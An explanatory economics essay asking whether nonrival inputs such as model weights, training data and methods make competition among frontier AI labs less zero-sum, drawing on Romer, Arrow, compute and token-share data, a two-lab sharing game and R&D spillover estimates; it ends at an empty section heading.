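# Do Nonrival Data and Model Weights Make Frontier AI Competition Less Zero-Sum?

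## What makes an input nonrival, and what "zero-sum" means

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They compete for customers, staff, computer chips and the lead. Training data, algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are files or descriptions, so a second developer can use a copy while the first keeps using the original. Economists call such inputs nonrival. Chips, electricity and researchers' working hours are rival, because while one developer is using them, others can't.

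A contest is zero-sum when one side's gains equal the other sides' losses. If a developer can share much of what it works with and still have all of it, competition in AI might be less zero-sum than competition over oil fields, for example. How far this holds depends on several things besides whether the inputs are nonrival in this sense.

Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, illustrates both kinds of input. It launched on 16 July 2026, with the weights due to follow on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had pushed it close to capacity, as ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reported. Moonshot had the weights but not enough chips to run them for more subscribers. Once the weights were out, other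 companies began to run the model too, and by the autumn Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eleven providers, including Amazon, Databricks and Moonshot itself. All eleven can run the same weights at the same time without getting in each other's way, but they need separate chips to do so, because a chip busy with one provider's requests is not free for another's.

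### Rivalry and excludability

In growth theory, the distinction between rivalry and excludability comes from Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). A good is rival if one person or firm's use of it prevents anyone else from using it at the same time. It is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. A patent can therefore make a design excludable, but the design remains nonrival.

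Theft illustrates the difference. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer 1990), a shorter paper from the same year, describes two former Du Pont employees who threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra unless it paid them $10 million. Du Pont could have kept making Lycra even if they had revealed the process, but it risked losing its exclusivity. Similarly, a developer whose weights leak still has a working model but no longer controls who else has it.

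The two properties give four combinations. The car, the parking space, the software and the physics below are Romer's examples.

| | Owner can exclude others | Exclusion is hard or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A car; an AI chip; an hour of a researcher's time | A parking space at a shopping centre; the capacity of a public website that data-collecting programs load |
| **Nonrival** | Copy-protected software; unpublished model weights; a private archive of user conversations | Basic physics; a published training method; model weights that anyone may download |

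Knowledge can be rival or nonrival, depending on whether it is recorded or exists only as a person's skill. Romer contrasts a design, which is nonrival, with a person's ability to add, which is rival because that person can be in only one place and training a second person costs as much as training the first. Similarly, a written-up training technique is nonrival, but an engineer's knack for getting a training run to work is rival.

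Some goods are nonrival only up to a point. Romer mentions the right to swim laps in a pool, where one more swimmer doesn't get in the others' way until the pool fills up. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to language models by giving each one a congestion point. This fits a hosted service, which is weights plus chips, but it describes the weights alone poorly. The paper's index of "publicness" rates Llama at 1.00 for nonrivalry and Qwen at 0.30, although anyone can copy either model's weights as often as they like. The score draws on rate limits and user numbers, so it measures how crowded a service is.

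Excludability also comes in degrees, even for weights that anyone can download. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets people use, copy, modify and sell the model. But a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) found that most of the seven providers on the marketplace OpenRouter were charging Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that providers bill by).

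DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came with a more permissive licence. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that the cost of renting chips limited the price of serving R1, because no single vendor controlled the weights. Moonshot's licence gives it some means of preventing other vendors from undercutting it in this way. The licence may not explain the matching prices, though, since Kimi K3 is a very large model and may simply be expensive to run.

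### Romer's argument from replication

Romer's central argument begins with a factory. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design of a hard disk drive, then builds a plant and hires 100 workers to make it. To double its output it builds a second identical plant and hires another 100 workers. It does not need a second design, because both plants can work from the one it has. Write *A* for the nonrival inputs, *X* for the rival ones and *F* for output:

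*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*F*(*A*, *X*)

Now suppose the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and that 20,000 hours would have produced a drive with one and a half times the storage. Two plants making the better drive turn out three times the original storage. The firm has doubled all its inputs and more than doubled its output:

*F*(2*A*, 2*X*) > 2*F*(*A*, *X*)

Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It follows from the modest premises that a firm can replicate a plant and that a better design has some value.

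In the textbook competitive market, price falls to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains that if output rises in proportion to the rival inputs, paying each of them the value of what it adds uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing to pay for the idea. The disk-drive firm would cover its wages and the interest on its factory, but it would never recover the cost of the 10,000 hours of design.

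An AI developer faces the same problem. Suppose, hypothetically, that training costs $100 million and running the model costs $2 per million tokens. At a price of $2, the developer loses $100 million however much it sells. At $3, it breaks even after 100 trillion tokens, provided no one else has the weights. A competitor with a copy has no training costs to recover, so it can make money at $2.10. Private firms can therefore fund research from sales only if someone can charge more than marginal cost, which requires being able to exclude others, at least partly and for a while. Romer accordingly describes technology as a nonrival, partially excludable good.

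One reply is that when chips are short, whoever has them earns more from them than they cost, and that surplus might fund research. Romer rejected the general form of this reply because, in a competitive market, the surplus is the ordinary return to the scarce input. If a firm tried to spend that return on research, the input's owner would take the input elsewhere.

Romer's argument shows that prices at marginal cost cannot repay research, but not that research would stop, because firms have other reasons to innovate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists several. Copying takes time, so an originator gets a head start even with no legal barrier. The originator may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. Doing research also builds the skill a firm needs to absorb other people's results. Bostrom thinks research spending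 might still fall if all the profits of exclusivity disappeared, which seems about right.

The replication argument is stronger for trained models than it was for disk drives. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* relates a developer's output to *T*, the compute used to train a model, and *I*, the compute used to run it. With *T* fixed, doubling *I* doubles output because twice as many copies are running. There is also a trade-off between the two, since a developer that cuts *T* by a factor of *x* can keep output steady by raising *I* by a factor of *x*^*c*. Epoch AI puts *c* at around 1, with considerable uncertainty. Output is therefore proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*. A developer that doubles its chips can double both *I* and *T*, which quadruples its output if *c* = 1. This result ignores any fall in prices, and Epoch AI expects the trade-off to hold over only a few orders of magnitude.

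Romer treated a skill as rival because it was tied to a person. When a skill is stored in model weights, the owner can copy it onto every chip they have.

This does not obviously make competition gentler. Increasing returns favour the largest firm, because it can spread the cost of training over the most customers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise suggests that high development costs and cheap replication may strengthen the firms already ahead. One firm can end up controlling an input that everyone could use at once and excluding others from it.

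### Arrow's dilemma

Kenneth Arrow had described the conflict almost thirty years earlier. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that a new method of production, once found, should be free to everyone apart from the cost of passing it on. Any higher price excludes people who could have used it at no extra cost, but a price of zero gives no one a reason to fund the research. Funding invention through property rights, Arrow wrote, leads to underuse "precisely to the extent that it is successful". For AI, this means that withholding weights or data causes a social loss even when the income from withholding them funded their creation.

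Arrow also explained why information is hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they already have it. Without legal protection, the first customer can copy the information and become a competitor. Even if a firm declines to sell its information, some of it will still reach others, because using it productively reveals part of it and employees change jobs. Arrow doubted that the law could fully solve these problems.

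### Are weights ideas or data?

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) distinguishes data from ideas. Both are information, meaning anything that a string of ones and zeros can fully represent. An idea is a set of instructions for making something. Data is all other information, such as medical records, driving logs, or a million labelled photographs. It helps to produce things, including new ideas, but is not itself the instructions for making them. In economists' terms, an idea is a production function and data is a factor of production.

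On this definition, weights look like ideas. Jones and Tonetti discuss a self-driving car whose software learns from recordings of expert drivers. They count the recordings as data and the finished program, which consists of forecasting rules with the estimated parameters filled in, as an idea. A language model's weights are parameters estimated from data in much the same way, and Moonshot's licence classifies them as "Software". *AI and the Economy* instead treats AI as capital, a factor of production like a machine. That description fits a deployed system, which includes the chips, better than it fits the weights alone, because a firm can use the same weights twice without buying them again.

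Weights are less like ideas in that they are easier to keep secret. Jones and Tonetti note that ideas spread as engineers change jobs, whereas a large body of data is easier to encrypt and monitor. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for an engineer to memorize, but an engineer can remember the methods used to produce them. Weights therefore probably belong partly in each category, since they work like instructions but their owner can guard them like data. A rival that obtains them gains the model's capability but learns little about how it was produced or how to train the next one.

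### What "zero-sum" means

Rivalry is a property of an input, while "zero-sum" describes payoffs, the amounts by which each side ends up better or worse off. A contest is zero-sum if everyone's gains and losses add up to zero in every outcome. A change that raises the total is positive-sum, and one that lowers it is negative-sum. The payoffs in this table are invented.

| What happens | Lab A | Lab B | Total |
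|---|---|---|---|
| A takes a customer worth 10 from B | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| B gives A a training method that saves A 6 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| The same gift also lets A take a customer worth 4 from B | +10 | −4 | +6 |
| Both spend 60 to win a contract worth 100, and A wins | +40 | −60 | −20 |

In the third row, the total is positive but B is worse off, so B will keep the method to itself unless A makes up the loss. A payment of 5 would do it, leaving A with 5 and B with 1. "Positive-sum" means that such a bargain exists, but the two labs may not find it or trust each other to keep it. The last row shows how labs can waste more on a race than the prize is worth. An accident that harmed every developer would be negative-sum in a more serious way.

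The total also depends on what one counts. Taboga's estimates of weekly use on OpenRouter cover the eighteen months after DeepSeek released R1. The figures for the four US labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) exclude those labs' own open-weight models.

| | Week of 20 January 2025 | Week of 20 July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, four US labs | 64% | 23% | −41 points |
| Share, everyone else | 36% | 77% | +41 points |
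| Tokens, four US labs | 0.34 trillion | 13.19 trillion | +12.85 trillion |
| Tokens, everyone else | 0.19 trillion | 44.81 trillion | +44.62 trillion |

The US labs lost exactly as much share of tokens as the others gained, because shares always add up to 100%, but the number of tokens grew enormously for both groups. These figures don't show whether the US labs were better off, because tokens are not profits, OpenRouter is one marketplace, and nobody knows how many tokens the US labs would have sold if R1 had never appeared.

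Competition can be zero-sum even when its inputs are nonrival, because the prize may still be rival. A lab that cares about revenue may be content with a smaller share of a much larger market. But if two labs care only about being ahead of each other, a method that speeds both up equally is worth nothing to either, and their contest stays zero-sum however freely the inputs can be copied. Bostrom's paper calls software and knowledge of algorithms non-rival goods, but it also warns that sharing them could tighten a race to build superintelligent AI first.

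## Sorting a lab's inputs into those that copy and those that run out

Frontier developers spend most of their money on inputs they cannot share. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute, the use of chips to train and run models. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) compares these estimates with figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute made up between 57% and 70% of spending at all three companies. Yet this compute mainly produces weights and knowledge of which methods work, both of which are nonrival.

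| Input | Rival? | What keeps others out | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Price, long contracts with cloud companies, export controls | Firmly while a contract runs, though the holder can rent them out |
| Electricity | Yes | Power contracts, grid connections | Firmly, since new supply takes years |
| Researchers' time | Yes | Pay, employment contracts | Weakly, since people leave |
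| Text from the public web | No | Copyright, licences, technical blocks | Weakly for text that labs already hold, better for new text |
| User data | No | Secrecy, security, privacy law | Firmly |
| Expert-written training tasks | No, but the experts' hours are | Contracts with suppliers, secrecy | Fairly firmly, though a supplier can make similar tasks for a rival |
| Algorithms and training methods | No | Secrecy, confidentiality agreements | For a while |
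| Unpublished weights | No | Security | Firmly, unless someone steals them |
| Published weights | No | A licence, at most | Barely |

An input can be rival without being in fixed supply. Chipmakers produce more chips every quarter, so a lab that loses an order to a competitor can usually still buy chips later. That delay matters a great deal over a year or two. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI equates the later figure to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10% to 15% of the AI compute then operating worldwide. Chips on this scale are hard to hide, so they are also the input that an agreement could most easily count.

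Employers have much less hold on researchers. California law voids most promises not to join a competitor, so labs there have to rely on pay and persuasion. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made enormous pay offers to researchers he wanted to hire and hand-delivered soup to them. When a researcher moves, the old employer loses their working hours, which are rival, and some of its exclusivity over the methods they remember.

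Expert-written tasks are used mainly in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Labs pay programmers, doctors and other specialists to write the tasks and the grading rules. A specialist can't spend the same hour working for two labs, but the finished task is a file that its supplier could sell to several. A lab that wants exclusive use of a task has to pay for that separately or write the task in-house.

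Labs keep their methods exclusive mainly through secrecy, and they take it seriously enough to censor outside evaluators. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

In the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

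Labs usually keep the amount of compute behind each model secret for competitive reasons, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The report covers an exception in December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He conceded that the disclosure hurt the company competitively. Many methods are public, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3.

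### Copied files on scarce chips

Neither kind of input is much use without the other. Moonshot had the weights of Kimi K3 but turned subscribers away because it didn't have enough chips. A lab also has to divide its chips between customers and research. Z.ai put 58% of its spending in the first half of 2025 into compute for research and training, the largest such share of the three companies in Epoch AI's breakdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

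Copying weights onto someone else's chips eases the conflict a little. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips might add about 25% to OpenAI's compute. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but doesn't control the chips, so it can't switch them to research.

Research itself needs both kinds of input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which *L* is research labour and *C* is the compute available for research:

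software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it about 1.37 times as fast. A lab has to double both to double its pace. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli's main conclusion does not depend on them.

The labour in this formula can be human or AI, which complicates the sorting. A lab can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, but every copy needs chips to run on. If a lab increased its research labour tenfold this way, adding chips to run the copies but no compute for experiments, the formula implies it would progress about 3.5 times as fast. As AI takes over more of the research, the shortage of talent partly becomes a shortage of chips.

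Some methods are also worth more to a lab with more compute. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design, the LSTM, in experiments at around 10¹⁵ operations. At around 10¹⁷ operations it needed one twenty-eighth, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. A small lab and a large one would both gain from that technique, but the large lab would gain far more. Publishing a method can therefore widen the gap between rivals even though each has a perfect copy.

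### Which kind limits progress?

The world's stock of AI chips is growing fast, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, though this could be a temporary dip before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Capacity for a particular task can also grow at a different rate from total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

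The leading labs are buying compute faster than the world is building it. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry was not buying enough to meet demand, even though the big cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion that year.

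Measuring progress in algorithms is harder, because nobody can count them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* like this:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute raises capability, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared large and small models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average estimate of *k* was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year a lab needed roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the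 same capability.

That figure is very uncertain. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, mostly because the three Llama families give different values of *k*. The same model implies that, if training compute had stayed fixed, frontier capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, compared with the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues observed. By this estimate, better algorithms and data account for a little over half of the progress, and more compute for the rest.

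Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. A comparison in Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is consistent with this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. This gain required a new method, but also chips and tasks to run it on.

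"Algorithmic" progress usually includes better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and model recipes by training small models on different pairings of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, well below the estimate by Ho and colleagues. A lower figure is expected because the experiments left out reinforcement learning, unpublished methods and large models. Patel and Han also suggest that the 3.7-fold figure understates the importance of recipes, because many of them exist to make very large training runs possible.

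It is difficult to tell whether a recent acceleration at OpenAI came from inputs that copy or inputs that run out. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text they have not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Growth in the world's computing capacity did not speed up similarly, which hints at better methods or data. But OpenAI may have moved more of its own chips into pretraining, and the test text came from OpenAI's own code.

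Chips still matter, because labs use them to find better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In Barnett's catalogue, the compute used to develop the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in research at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli points out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy them more compute, and AI's share falls below half once Tadepalli accounts for this. Barnett nevertheless concluded that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow innovation dramatically. The evidence is consistent with knowledge accounting for much of the progress and chips limiting how quickly labs can produce more knowledge.

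### Does scarcity drive the hurry, or exclusivity?

One explanation for why labs race is scarcity: chips and talented people are limited, and whoever grows first gets them. Another is excludability: knowledge that only one lab has is valuable until the others catch up. More chip factories would relieve scarcity but would do little about excludability. Sharing methods would do little about scarcity, but if labs are racing for exclusive knowledge, it would reduce the reward for getting there first, along with some of the income that pays for research.

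Demand for chips supports the scarcity diagnosis. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Labs use revenue from customers to buy the chips that produce their next models, so a lab that falls behind on sales may also fall behind on chips and models. Tae Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI has used this argument with its backers, presenting its larger supply of compute as a reason to prefer it.

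The squeeze on compute could also get worse. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could grow by outbidding everyone else. In a scenario from Epoch AI, the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, neither could keep growing at the same pace unless chip production sped up or it took capacity from the other.

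The best evidence for the excludability diagnosis is that chips alone have not put any company in front. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year under the deal. xAI already had the chips and chose to let a competitor use them, though the deal also shows how badly Anthropic needed them. Anthropic's cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet its revenue was catching up with OpenAI's. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their figures.

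Leads are also short, so a lab has reason to use one quickly. In late 2025, the ten most capable models in the data of Ho and colleagues were within about 0.2 units of each other, equal to a little over four months of progress at the usual rate. A lab with a better method has roughly that long to charge for something nobody else can offer. If it spends two of those months on extra safety tests, it loses about half of that time.

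A thought experiment helps to separate the two diagnoses. In the first case, all weights and methods are public as soon as they exist, but chips remain scarce. Labs would still compete for chips, electricity and the people who know how to use them. They would have much less reason to rush out a new model, because every competitor could offer the same model on the same day. Skipping a month of tests would give a lab almost no advantage over its rivals.

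If chips were plentiful but every lab kept its weights secret, labs would no longer compete for hardware, but the reward for being first would remain and might well grow. Today, when the lab with the best model runs out of capacity, some of its customers have to go elsewhere. With enough chips, it could serve them all, and the runner-up would lose those customers.

On this test, exclusivity seems to be the stronger reason to rush a model's release, while scarcity seems to be the stronger reason to rush to build data centres. The answer is less clear for a competitor that wants to be ahead for its own sake, such as a government that fears a rival's military. Even if everything were public, it would still rush to get more chips, because the same method achieves more with more chips. It might also train the next model sooner if a published method brought the goal within reach, which is the danger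 Bostrom saw in sharing.

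## Judging whether one lab's gain is another's loss

Whether one side's gain is the other's loss depends mostly on the prize they are competing for. A company may want revenue while a government wants military superiority, even if both rely on the same chips and weights. Some prizes are divisible, so rivals can split them. Some grow as the technology improves or spreads. Others are positional, meaning they are valuable because their holder is ahead of someone else.

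| Prize | Divisible? | Growing? | Positional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Yes | Yes, very fast | No, though market share is |
| Leadership that locks in customers | Partly | Yes, while new customers keep arriving | Largely |
| Military or political advantage | Hardly | Not between two adversaries | Yes |
| Survival | No, since everyone keeps it or loses it together | No | No |

Sales are the easiest case to judge. In the eighteen months after R1's release, the four leading US labs lost most of their share of OpenRouter's tokens but handled far more traffic there. Taboga estimates that nearly all of the loss came between January and July 2026, and that the labs' weekly tokens almost tripled over the same six months.

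Leading is valuable in itself if the customers a lab wins while ahead stay after a rival overtakes it. They have some reasons to stay, since chat histories don't move easily between providers, and companies spend time connecting a coding agent to their systems and adjusting their prompts to one model's habits. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter from mid-2025, when closed models still handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, even though open models cost $0.23 and reached about 90% of their performance. Part of that premium may have paid for the better performance, but part of it probably reflects the difficulty of switching.

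Customers leave when the savings are large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. The drop in the US labs' share in 2026 also suggests that lock-in is weak on OpenRouter, but OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. A bank that needs audits, guarantees about its data and a supplier it can sue is likely to move more slowly. First place doesn't last long either. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis' index.

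Military advantage is much closer to zero-sum. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a test in which 20 people using the Pentagon's Maven Smart System selected targets as quickly and efficiently as a 2,000-person cell had in the 2003 Iraq war. If two opposing armies both acquire such a system, both save on staff, but neither becomes faster than the other. Späth calls AI "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Other states are in a different position because they can get AI good enough for their purposes without building a frontier model.

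Späth also observes that open models keep catching up with the frontier within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a finishing line. A lead of a few months decides a contest only if the leader can use it to achieve something lasting, such as winning a war or improving its models so quickly that nobody catches up. Someone who expects neither should treat the military prize as a series of temporary advantages, each still positional but worth less than a lasting one.

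All the competitors have an interest in surviving, and an AI catastrophe would harm the lab that caused it, its rivals and everyone else. Each side therefore has a reason to care about the other's safety even if it resents the other's progress, so even a purely military race is not entirely zero-sum.

### An illustration with two labs

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, each of two labs scores an outcome as its own capability minus *w* times its rival's, where *w* is how much it minds the rival's progress. At *w* = 0 it doesn't mind, and at *w* = 1 it cares only about the gap between their capabilities.

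Suppose that sharing a method gives the receiver 10 units of capability and returns 2 to the sharer, perhaps because the receiver's engineers find faults in the method and report them. A lab that shares without getting the other's method in exchange changes its own payoff by:

2 − 10*w*

That is positive only if *w* is below 0.2. If both labs share, each gains 10 from the other's method and 2 from its own, so each lab's payoff changes by:

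12 − 12*w*

That is positive for any *w* below 1.

| *w* | Both share | Only one shares: payoff to the sharer | Only one shares: payoff to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +10.8 each | +1 | +9.8 |
| 0.5 | +6 each | −3 | +9 |
| 1 | 0 each | −8 | +8 |

At *w* = 0.1, each lab would share even if the other gave nothing back. At *w* = 0.5, both would gain 6 from an exchange, but each does better by withholding. Withholding brings a lab 9 instead of 6 if the other shares, and avoids a loss of 3 if the other withholds. Both therefore withhold and gain nothing, although an enforceable agreement to share would make both better off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *w* is between 0.2 and 1.

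At *w* = 1, the payoffs add up to zero whatever the labs do, so no deal to share can make them all better off. Some models of AI competition assume this. In *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), for example, each developer's payoff is its own position minus its best rival's, which amounts to *w* = 1 when there are only two developers.

Labs may keep secrets even when their contest isn't zero-sum. In this example, a lab withholds at any *w* above 0.2, so we would expect Anthropic's redactions from METR's report at 0.3 as well as at 1. Secrecy shows that a lab doesn't want to give something away for nothing, but finding out whether it would trade requires offering it something in return.

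Deals between rivals are more informative. A lab that cared only about the gap would not rent a data centre to a competitor short of chips unless it expected the money to help it more than the data centre helped the competitor. xAI's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggests that xAI's *w* toward Anthropic is well below 1, or that it badly wanted the money. Some companies also own stakes in their rivals. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in Anthropic, so when Anthropic does well, Alphabet loses some business to it but also owns a more valuable stake. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

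The threshold of 0.2 is the sharer's return divided by the receiver's gain, so it depends on what the labs share. If the sharer got back 5 instead of 2, it would benefit from sharing unilaterally at any *w* below 0.5. Sharing a method that prevents accidents without making models more capable might benefit the sharer at an even higher *w*, because it lowers the sharer's risk while giving its rival little competitive advantage.

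### Separating spillovers from business stealing

Economists have measured similar effects among American companies in general. When one firm does more research, other firms may learn from it (a spillover) and may also lose customers to that firm (business stealing). Both can happen at once, so comparing one firm's research with another's profits shows only the net effect.

To separate the two, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, measured how close firms are in technology and how close they are in the markets they sell to. Technological closeness comes from patents. Write *T*ᵢ for the list of shares of firm *i*'s patents that fall into each technology class. The basic measure for firms *i* and *j* is then:

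closeness = (*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| × |*T*ⱼ|)

Technological closeness is 0 if two firms have no patent classes in common and 1 if they divide their patents among classes in the same way. For example, a firm with half its patents in chips and half in displays scores 0.71 against a firm with all its patents in chips. Market closeness uses the same formula, with shares of sales in each industry instead of shares of patents.

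For each firm, the economists then added up all the other firms' accumulated research, once weighted by technological closeness and once by market closeness. If firm A uses the same technology as firm B but sells to different customers, more research at A should help B. If A uses different technology but sells to B's customers, more research at A should hurt B. Pairs like these let the economists estimate the two effects separately.

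A surge in demand could raise both research and productivity across a whole field, which would look like a spillover. To separate the two, Bloom and colleagues used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others. They found that spillovers outweighed business stealing and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm doing the research.

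Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. They calculated the two returns as follows:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%

The 2.345 is the median ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated research. The 0.015 means that a firm with 1% more accumulated research produces 0.015% more. The 0.231 means that a firm produces 0.231% more when technologically similar firms have 1% more accumulated research. The 0.043 represents the business a firm takes from its rivals. This counts toward the private return but not the social return, because the rivals lose the business that the firm gains.

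In this calculation, a typical firm therefore gained about three-quarters of its private return on additional research (0.043 out of 0.058) at its competitors' expense, through business stealing. Even so, the research was worth about four times as much to society as to the firm. To get this result, Lucking and colleagues make the strong simplifying assumptions that all firms are alike in size and in their links to others, and that half of the market value a firm loses to rivals comes from lower output and half from lower prices.

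Applying this average to AI labs is risky, because OpenAI and Anthropic are close in both technology and customers. The study's figures allow a rough calculation for such a pair. In the late 1980s, a 1% increase in research by technologically similar firms raised a firm's market value by 0.237%, while a 1% increase by firms in similar markets lowered it by 0.081%. But the first group did much more research, with a median of about $41 billion compared with $16 billion for the second, so an extra $1 billion was a smaller percentage increase. If a firm that matched another on both measures did an extra $1 billion of research, the other's value would rise by about 0.58% through spillovers and fall by about 0.52% through competition.

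The two effects nearly cancel out. This calculation combines estimates and medians from different periods, and none of the firms was a frontier AI lab. Still, it shows how a firm's research can benefit society greatly while barely helping the firm's closest rival. Much of the benefit goes to firms that use similar technology in other markets.

The study also found a race-like pattern. In the late 1980s, firms didn't noticeably change their research spending when competitors in the same markets did more research. By 2010–2015, a 10% increase in competitors' research went with an increase of about 0.8% in a firm's own research relative to its sales. Lucking and colleagues note that research could become an "arms race", with firms doing too much of it, if business stealing outweighed spillovers. They found that spillovers were larger, but their social return counts only output, so a discovery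 that increased sales and also made a catastrophe more likely would count as a pure gain.

Stock-market booms can distort these estimates too. In market-value data, spillovers looked 48% larger and business stealing 38% smaller between 1995 and 2004 than in the late 1980s. The productivity data showed much less change. Lucking and colleagues attribute the difference to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy firms around the dot-com boom. Investors' enthusiasm for AI could likewise make rivals' research look more mutually beneficial than it is.

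### What revenue and share prices can show

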